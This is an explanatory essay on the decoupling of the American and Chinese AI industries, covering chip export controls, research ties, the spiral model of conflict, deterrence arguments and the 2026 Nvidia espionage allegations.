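# Decoupling of the US and Chinese AI ecosystems and the risk of misunderstanding and conflict

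## How the American and Chinese AI industries are connected, and what decoupling means

Decoupling means cutting the links between two countries' industries, whether governments order it or it happens gradually. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to the United States and China, which built their industries with shared people, papers, chips, money and code. Both countries now enlist civilian technology companies in a contest between great powers. Critics of decoupling argue that it cuts human ties, widens disagreement over values and makes each government more likely to misjudge the other, perhaps to the point of war. Defenders reply that the ties were dangerous because they strengthened a rival.

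Both camps are talking about what specialists call an AI ecosystem, meaning the researchers, companies, chips, capital, data, models and rules through which a country develops and uses AI. By the mid-2010s, the American and Chinese ecosystems overlapped in most of these.

### What the two industries shared

Until 2018, American licensing policy let firms throughout the semiconductor supply chain sell in China. That trade brought American companies revenue and helped China develop some competitive abilities of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). American firms also set up joint ventures in China to enter the market and hire. The best-known case in AI software is the Beijing laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*,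 2025).

The laboratory had five employees when Microsoft (1998) announced it, and the plan was to reach 100 within a few years. Its head was Kai-Fu Lee, a speech recognition specialist who much later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Microsoft was attracted by the number of trained people, counting more than 3,500 computer scientists and doctoral students at Beijing's leading institutions. It planned partnerships with Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In a later decade, Microsoft spent more than $1 billion on research and development in China. It also invested in startup incubators jointly with the Chinese government.

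The laboratory's most famous result dates from 2015, when a team under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks. Neural networks consist of layers, and those with very many layers had trained badly. The team let each block of layers pass its input straight through and learn only a correction to it, which made networks of more than a hundred layers practical. Because the team published the method and released its code, American companies could use it as freely as Chinese ones, and nearly every large model since then has used some version of it. Former staff joined companies across the Chinese industry, and some took senior posts at SenseTime, a computer-vision company, and at DeepSeek, whose openly released language model surprised American competitors in early 2025. University researchers in the two countries had also formed their own ties, and Americans and Chinese came to write more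 AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* accuses Microsoft of having trained a generation of Chinese experts and passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and its surveillance of its own people. Microsoft's managers agree that the laboratory trained people who went on to work elsewhere in China, but they are proud of it. Residual networks complicate the criticism, because in that case the knowledge flowed to America as well.

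### Five kinds of decoupling

"Decoupling" can refer to a result or to the measures used to achieve it. In an April 2025 essay for the Internet Governance Project, two doctoral students at the University of Manchester describe the result as less collaboration, less mutual dependence, and diverging technical paths. The measures depend on what a government wants to cut, and the US and Chinese governments have chosen rather different ones.

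The United States restricts China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment mainly through export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring specified goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters may supply only with a license, sets performance limits above which any chip needs a license, and applies some of its rules to foreign factories that use American technology. Washington has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. One stated reason for the controls is military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve military needs, and vice versa. China has restricted exports of its own, chiefly of materials such as gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. According to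 CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the Chinese government also encourages buyers to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary".

The United States later restricted American investment in advanced chips and certain types of AI in China, through Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed in 2023, and a 2024 rule that put it into effect. Chinese investment in America has to pass a security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. China's regulators have used antitrust reviews to stop some American semiconductor deals and attach conditions to others. Some of these conditions work against separation. Terms from 2020, for example, oblige Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

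Companies themselves are responsible for much of the decoupling in models and online services. OpenAI does not serve China, although Microsoft sells Chinese corporate customers access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*. Withholding a service also makes it harder to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to go further with a control on model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy of the model, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In China the pressure comes through government purchasing. Guidelines from 2017 favor "safe and reliable" products, and Microsoft told Reuters that Beijing has not regarded any foreign operating system as compliant. American institutions have also imposed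 bans. The University System of Georgia, for example, prohibited DeepSeek, citing data security.

People-to-people ties are personal and professional links outside government, such as study, joint research, jobs and conferences. Governments can cut them directly. In October 2022, for example, the United States began requiring Americans to get a license before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. More often the damage is indirect. Export controls limited the chips and models that Microsoft's engineers in China could use, and the company considered closing its Beijing laboratory but instead opened others in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo. In 2024 it offered 1,000 top engineers in China a move to the United States or three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, Reuters's sources said. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and companies, where they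 could do research at the same level and stay near their families. The controls were meant to keep American technology out of China, but they also helped move experienced people from an American employer to Chinese ones.

The last connection is knowledge, which the two industries share through joint projects, publications, patents and open-source code. The usual control is to make researchers responsible for checks. National guidelines typically ask academics to look into a foreign partner's military links and to consult lists of sanctions and controlled technology, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The Manchester students report fewer joint projects, patent-sharing agreements and Chinese citations of American research, but give no figures. Published research and open-source code have stayed largely open, and in September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed both among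 the parts of the chip supply chain that China could reach.

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), or S.321, would cut nearly all of these connections at once. Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill on January 29, 2025. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China, and exports of them to China. "Technology" here includes chips, operating systems and cloud services. The bill defines AI to include any process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover a lot of ordinary software. Under this wording, an American who downloaded a Chinese model might well be importing it. The bill would also make every Chinese university, research laboratory and company an "entity of concern". Americans could not do AI research with any of them,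 and the bill would also restrict financial interests, according to the entry under the same title (2025) in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

Congress has shown little interest in the bill. LegiScan's page under the same title (2025) lists one sponsor, no amendments and no action beyond referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and this was still the case in July 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

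### Chip controls from 2018 to November 2026

Washington has put most of its effort into chips, and its policy there has changed direction more than once.

- **2018–2020.** The first Trump administration mostly targeted companies by name. It put the telecommunications firm Huawei on the Entity List, and in 2020 it extended the controls to any manufacturer in the world that used American technology to make Huawei's chips.
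- **October 2022.** The Biden administration began to control chips by performance, whoever the Chinese buyer was. The rules caught Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used the H800.
- **October 2023.** New thresholds based on total processing performance and performance density caught those chips too. Nvidia brought out the weaker H20.
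- **2024.** The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity, and put 140 more Chinese organizations on the Entity List.
- **2025.** In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May. It also put a license requirement on the H20, then in August approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials responded by raising security concerns about the chip.
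- **December 2025–January 2026.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. Applications had previously faced a presumption of denial. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced, officials would judge each one separately, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Since the chips come from Taiwan, the stop for testing let the government collect a 25% import tariff on them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains.
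- **July–August 2026.** A Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing then admitted a first batch for ByteDance and Tencent under import licenses of its own, but most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

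By November 2026, American companies could legally sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, but the trade had nearly stopped. Nvidia told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25 and was no longer shipping any, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers who were building their own chips, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That can't be the full explanation, because around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong after Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chinese companies' need for computing power was growing, so they probably wanted more chips than their government would let in.

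Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Controls on physical exports had not covered remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing anything. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips bound for any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations. The same document abolished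 the control on model weights, which had not been enforced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The Trump administration has used the term this way since September 2026, including in talks with China, and it does not imply a system more capable than people.

### De-risking, interdependence and the ways rivals misjudge each other

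Bessent denied in November 2026 that the United States wanted to decouple its economy from China's. "We just need to de-risk," he said. De-risking means cutting only the links judged dangerous and keeping the rest. American policy that month fit the description fairly well, since the best chips stayed off limits while the two governments discussed lower tariffs on some $30 billion of each other's non-strategic goods. The idea is harder to apply to AI because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. Much therefore depends on who decides which links are dangerous, and a supporter of S.321 could call that bill de-risking too.

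Two countries are interdependent when cutting the links between them would hurt both. In 2025 the United States began requiring licenses to sell chip-design software to China, while China was holding back rare earth magnets that American firms needed. Neither country could easily replace what the other had restricted, and in July China agreed to resume licensing the magnets and the United States lifted the software requirement.

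A misperception is a false belief about a rival's abilities, intentions or likely response. For example, Chinese analysts might see an American AI company sign a contract with the Pentagon and wrongly conclude that its civilian chatbot gathers intelligence. A colleague who had worked at the company might correct them, as might a track-two dialogue, in which experts who do not officially represent their governments discuss security. States have also created formal arrangements to correct misperceptions, such as the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to see what the others' forces are doing.

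Two governments can frighten each other without any such mistake. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. If one navy uses AI to find submarines near its ports, the other has reason to worry about its own submarines and may build more, which alarms the first navy. Chip policy partly fits this pattern. American officials justify the controls partly by China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry, and the controls give Chinese officials a reason to want one. But Beijing adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before Washington began tightening controls, so the controls may have sped up the drive but did not start it.

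Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as when a quarrel over fishing boats brings in warships. It is inadvertent when a deliberate action intensifies or widens the conflict without anyone intending it to. For example, one side might jam a satellite to stop a few surveillance drones, unaware that the same satellite carries the other side's warning of nuclear attack. The officers who lose that warning would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the jamming is the start of a nuclear strike.

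## The case that decoupling makes conflict more likely

Officers who lose a warning satellite have only minutes to decide what the loss means, so a lot depends on what they and their political leaders already believe about the other country. Critics of decoupling think years of separation make both groups more likely to assume the worst.

No single author makes the whole argument. Parts of it come from writing on the rhetoric of an AI race, parts from an older theory of how wars start, and parts from recent essays by a scholar in Beijing. Put together at its strongest, it has six steps:

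1. Companies become strategic assets. A government starts to buy from, protect and direct its AI companies for the sake of national power. This makes contact suspect only if officials also believe that what an engineer knows would help the rival's armed forces, and that a conference or a job move could carry it across.
2. Contact with the rival becomes suspect. Employers and universities begin to check travel, joint papers and hiring. Ties then shrink if individuals expect to pay for them, for example with a refused visa or a lost security clearance. No law has to forbid anything.
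3. Ties shrink. This leaves a government less informed only if the ties used to carry information about the rival's intentions and that information reached officials. It also has to be true that embassies, spies and published papers can't supply the same thing.
4. Each side knows less about the other and meets it mainly through official rhetoric. Officials will read ambiguous acts as hostile if the rhetoric is more threatening than the rival's real plans and they treat it as a guide to those plans.
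5. Officials read ambiguous acts as hostile. A contract between an AI laboratory and a defense ministry starts to look like preparation for an attack. Officials respond by arming or restricting if they think firmness is safer than reassurance.
6. Each side arms or restricts further. The rival's officials reason in the same way, so they draw their own companies closer and the sequence starts again. For it to end in war, and not just in an expensive quarrel, there also has to be a dispute in which waiting seems more dangerous than acting, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

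Five links connect the argument's six steps, and any of them could fail. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance of holding. Critics of decoupling can correctly reply that hostility doesn't need every link, because a Pentagon contract may alarm Beijing even if no researcher has missed a conference. But this reply reduces the argument to a general worry about arms races and leaves out its distinctive claim, that governments which lose human ties end up knowing less than they otherwise would.

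### How the argument took shape

The early work was about the language of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both an actual race and talking as if there were one, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. The two Cambridge researchers wrote a few months after China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they accepted that race talk partly reflected real changes in strategy. But a government may also respond to such talk before any rival has begun to race.

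Later that year, *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, 2018) reviewed a book by Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI, and the reviewers thought he had exaggerated. For example, analysts had cited a $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund as evidence of China's strength, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, and Samsung had spent more than twice that on its chip business in 2017 alone. The reviewers warned that such exaggeration feeds the belief that whatever one country gains the other must lose, and that a return to a Cold War mindset could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. They still wanted measures against illicit technology transfer.

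Lee had run American companies' operations in China and knew both industries from the inside, yet the reviewers judged that he got China wrong. His case complicates the view that contact corrects errors. Other people erred in the opposite direction. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model so close to the best American ones that it shocked Silicon Valley, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Its author, Xiao Qian, is a deputy director at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing.

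Hagendorff (2019) argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that an AI race, whether real or only a story, makes cooperation and dialogue between research groups and companies less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggested in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the mere belief that power is moving from the West to Asia might add to the sense of an arms race and discourage international coordination. They thought it conceivable that this would lead to an "AI cold war dynamic" that made fighting more likely, though their reasoning supports little more than that possibility.

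In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further. He examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than people, and intends to use it to dominate the world. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar criticism, that the real race is mostly among American companies.

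The main evidence is Chinese policy. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as the most capable people. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote that article, so it isn't independent support.

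This had begun to change by 2026. China's five-year plan, released in March, mentions exploring paths to general AI, and in September Xiao noted that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, were discussing AGI in public. Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared that the fiction would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and this may be the start of that. Or Chinese developers may simply have noticed how much the technology was improving.

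An incident in Shanghai shows how American talk of an AI race could help bring one about. In July 2025 the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The American researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference at the time. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant in one of the meetings said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. By this account, American rhetoric had weakened the Chinese who were least inclined to race, and Sacks learned about it because she was there. This is only an anecdote, but critics of decoupling expect it to deprive governments of this kind of information.

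The timing of the race story also weakens the critics' argument. American fears of losing to China emerged in 2017, when the two industries still had close ties, so lost contact can't have created the belief in a race. At most, it has made that belief harder to correct.

AI may need more of this correction than older weapons did. Planes and missiles are easy to count, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each could go to war expecting to win. Satellites can photograph a rival's missile silos and data centers, but to learn what the engineers in a data center are trying to build, a government needs spies or people who know those engineers.

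Xiao's essays extend the argument to accidents. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she warns that race language encourages policymakers to interpret even defensive measures as offensive, and that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a coordinated attack. Because these systems act so quickly, there would be little time to find out which it was. In May 2026 she reported that track-two talks had continued quietly despite the tension (Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*), but by September she wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She added that they needed to be able to talk without worrying that taking part would make future travel or academic exchanges harder.

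Her September essay also describes a series of reciprocal measures. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of network-connected power inverters. China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude. Xiao fears a "cycle of escalation". She asks more of Washington than of Beijing, but she faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the two governments' new AI talks. The list isn't evidence that lost contact caused any of these measures, because ordinary caution or retaliation would explain them equally well.

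There is less evidence for the last part of the argument, that such a cycle could lead to fighting. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, potentially in the Taiwan Strait. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the researchers who run Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI after watching people play it. But players don't face the consequences of a real war, so their choices are weak evidence of what governments would do.

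### Jervis's spiral model

This argument rests on the spiral model, which Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, set out in a 1976 book. The model starts from the security dilemma. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) traces that dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. A state may be sure its rival is peaceful today but not know what the rival will want in ten years, and it can't guarantee its own future behavior either. So it arms, and the rival arms in response and comes to see it as hostile. The first state knows it meant no harm, so the rival's reaction looks unprovoked, and it arms again.

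In this model, two states that both prefer the status quo can still become enemies because each fears the other. The model applies easily to AI companies. An American official might bring an AI laboratory into defense work as a precaution against falling behind. Officials in Beijing then see one of the world's most capable companies working for the American military, and bring their own companies into defense work. Neither government can tell from the other's behavior whether it is acting out of fear or ambition.

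Scholars can't easily tell either, because behavior alone rarely reveals whether a security dilemma exists. Jervis thought that historians have to go to the archives to find out, and that even then the answer can change as they ask more questions. The Cuban missile crisis looked at first like a case of mutual fear. Later research indicated that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which makes his motive look offensive. But he probably cared about Berlin because he wanted to shore up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which makes it look defensive again. Historians can still disagree about 1962 even with access to Soviet documents, so nobody can be certain in 2026 that the rivalry over AI is a spiral.

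Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, which reassurance cannot solve. Both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but technology or a changing balance of power makes safety unattainable. Superintelligence could create a dilemma like this. Officials who think that whoever builds it first will control the world fear what any future government on the other side could do with it. Accurate reports from an American engineer's friends in Beijing that the Chinese government means well today would therefore do little to reassure such officials in Washington.

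In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute a claim often made by supporters of racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that restraint can be in a country's own interest, because its racing makes the other more likely to race and the benefits of winning may be smaller than people assume. If they are right, a country's best choice may depend on what its rival plans to do, so information about those plans matters.

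People who favor firmness usually have a different model in mind, in which war starts because an aggressor doubts that others will fight. Both models blame misperception, but of opposite kinds, according to a course note on MIT OpenCourseWare. Jervis (1988) found in *War and Misperception* that states had gone to war both after overestimating a rival's hostility and after underestimating it. The British and French leaders who tried to appease Hitler completely misread him. Jervis wrote that if they had understood him, their countries would have fought much earlier, while the balance of forces was in their favor. Knowing more about a rival therefore makes peace more likely only when the new information is reassuring.

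### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates about the United States or China. A state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival seeks domination and a 70% chance that it seeks only security. It then sees the rival enlist an AI company. There is a 90% chance that a rival seeking domination would do this, and a 60% chance that a rival seeking only security would, because frightened states enlist companies too.

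It helps to imagine 1,000 such rivals. Of the 300 that seek domination, 270 enlist the company, and so do 420 of the 700 that seek security. That makes 690 in all, and 270 of the 690 is 39%. The same calculation in probabilities, which statisticians know as Bayes' theorem, is:

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

The state should be somewhat more worried. It then receives a reassuring report through professional contacts, such as engineers who know people at the company and say its work is defensive. The chance of such a report is 0.3 if the rival seeks domination and 0.8 if it seeks security. Of the 690 rivals, 81 that seek domination and 336 that seek security would produce one. The estimated chance that the rival seeks domination falls to 81 out of 417, or 19%, which is lower than the state's original estimate.

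But a rival that seeks domination might choose who travels and tell them what to say. Suppose it could fake the report as easily as a peaceful rival could send it, so that the probability of the report is 0.8 in both cases. The numbers become 216 and 336, and the estimate stays at 39%, so the state has learned nothing from the meeting, however friendly it was. The argument against decoupling therefore depends on contact that a hostile government would find hard to stage. Hundreds of unsupervised conversations over several years would probably qualify, but a delegation reading from approved notes would not.

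An honest channel can also raise fear. If the channel is open and no reassuring report arrives, 189 rivals that seek domination remain and only 84 that seek security, so the estimated chance that the rival seeks domination should rise to 69%. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate stays at 39%. Contact makes fear more accurate, but its supporters don't always mention that it can be expected to lower fear only if the rival really is peaceful.

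Isolation can also distort the first part of the calculation. Suppose officials have lost touch with how people in the other country think, and assume that a state seeking only security would enlist an AI company with probability 0.2. The same act then raises their estimate from 30% to 66%. They make this mistake without being lied to, because they have forgotten that a frightened country might behave this way. They could have worked that out from what their own government was doing.

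### Whether hostility causes the separation

Defenders of decoupling can accept this arithmetic and still say that the critics have cause and effect backwards. Governments cut ties because they already distrust each other over real disputes, such as the future of Taiwan. Sending researchers to each other's conferences would not resolve those disputes.

Beijing's chip plan and American fears of an AI race both came before the main export controls, which gives this objection some support. Historians have had the same argument about the Cold War. Jervis describes a traditional school that sees the Soviet Union as inherently expansionist and thinks more conciliation would have been useless, or would even have invited more pressure.

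The usual reply is that hostility and separation can reinforce each other. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict in which each side's hostile behavior brings out more from the other. The definition doesn't require the original quarrel to be a misunderstanding. A government might end a research partnership because the other side really did steal technology, and then misread that side's next naval drone test because it has nobody left to ask.

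The reply is sound, but its importance depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose initial hostility leads to cuts in ties, the cuts add a tenth as much hostility, and each addition has the same effect in turn. Total hostility ends up only 11% higher than it would have been without the feedback. If each round adds half as much hostility as the one before, the total doubles. If each round adds as much or more, hostility grows without limit.

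Washington has loosened its chip controls as well as tightened them, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI, two years after the previous round. These events don't look like feedback growing without limit. Either the feedback is fairly weak, or other things limit it, such as Nvidia's interest in selling chips and both leaders' interest in trade.

Removing the feedback might be worthwhile even if it is weak, because governments can reopen a research exchange much more easily than they can settle the future of Taiwan. But exchanges can also transfer technology across the border, because an engineer who can explain a rival's intentions usually knows a good deal about its technology.

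## The case that separation makes conflict less likely

Defenders of decoupling think the advantages that contact gives a rival matter more than what the two sides learn from it. They argue that ties give a rival knowledge it can use in a war, that a clear lead deters attack and leaves time to make AI safe, and that depending on a rival for anything vital lets it use that dependence for coercion. Chinese officials agree that such dependence is dangerous.

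### Leaks, deterrence and time for safety work

Much of what the two industries share is already public, so it can't leak. The valuable secrets are mostly practical knowledge, such as how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on a single training run. People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some steal it. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI infrastructure while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. American agencies also accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, but the Google case is better evidence because a court examined it. However, a ban on joint research would not have stopped the engineer, because he was an employee.

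The deterrence argument became American policy in 2022. In September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department began controlling exports of AI chips based on the chips' performance.

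Leaders seldom attack when they expect to lose, and AI may soon help decide which side can find the other's submarines and break into its networks. If decoupling keeps American forces plainly better at these things, a Chinese leader can't count on a quick victory over Taiwan. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Critics of decoupling point out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, which makes such disagreements likely. Defenders can answer that a big enough lead would be clear without precise measurement. But a rival that expects to fall further behind may attack early.

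A lead might also make it easier to be careful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. An older mathematical model, from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives this some support. In the model, several teams with different levels of skill race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take, though care slows it down. The leader can be careful when the gaps in skill are large, but every team neglects safety when they are small. The model also finds that the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, because teams that know they are level have the most to gain from taking a risk. That result is uncomfortable for people who want more contact.

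This argument is hard to apply to chip controls because companies, not countries, train models. Suppose the best American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one but only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. It can spend one month on extra safety work before it loses first place. Tighter controls might extend its lead over the Chinese company to fifteen months, but they wouldn't change its lead over the American competitor. To use the rest of the lead over China for safety work, American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

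### Dependence as a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how ordinary commerce can become a means of coercion. Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because participants want to connect where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. American officials used its data to trace terrorist funding, and American and European pressure led it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

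The supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer hubs than banking does. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, a company in Taiwan makes them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. American export rules reach all three. The panopticon effect is also starting to appear. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that the company had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help identify and locate its chips after they leave its immediate customers. He conceded that some countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Although American officials would see the software as a way to catch smugglers, Chinese officials would see a computer in a Chinese data center reporting its location to an American company.

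China had learned the danger of chokepoints in April 2018, when the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations, and it survived only because President Trump agreed to a settlement. That May, Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that their country could not get the most important technologies by buying or begging for them. In a 2020 speech he added the aim of making foreign supply chains more dependent on China, so that it could deter others from cutting off its supplies. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth magnets followed that plan closely and achieved their purpose.

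Chinese officials present self-reliance as defensive. In November 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to "independent innovation and open cooperation" and accused Washington of seeking a technological "blockade" (AFP, *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'*, 2026). By this reasoning, China would not need to fight for supplies if no other country could cut them off. Americans who want to mine and refine their own rare earths reason the same way.

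Each government would like to be independent while the other stays dependent. They can't both have that, but they could both become independent, and then neither would have much to threaten the other with. With full separation, the United States would lose the leverage that chip controls now provide, since threatening to withhold chips wouldn't work on a country that no longer wants them. American advocates of controls don't always say whether they want to use that leverage or to end the dependence that creates it.

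### The Nvidia affair

In late 2026, people who think close ties are dangerous gained a new case to cite, though some of it is alleged rather than established.

On October 29 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a Chinese spy plot had targeted Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, according to *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the events. On November 8 Nvidia's board announced an inquiry into whether he had been the "target of a foreign intelligence effort", in the words of the Associated Press's *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). He had acknowledged an extramarital affair. The woman was Alice Huang, who is not related to him and had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that bought Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23 after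 Trump pressed it to. The Justice Department is criminally investigating possible export violations involving Megaspeed, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had long denied that smugglers were taking the company's chips to China, but on December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the smuggling occurred further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers.

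The espionage allegation is unproven. According to the Times, American intelligence agencies had determined that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, but Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. A department official said on December 3 that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the House in a written statement that he did not believe he had shared confidential information with Alice Huang and had not thought she was an intelligence asset. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the allegation "groundless" and "a smear against China" (Xinhua, *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

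The accusation that Megaspeed diverted chips is also unproved. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Its assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion. That growth is a reason to investigate, but many honest companies were buying chips as fast as they could in those years.

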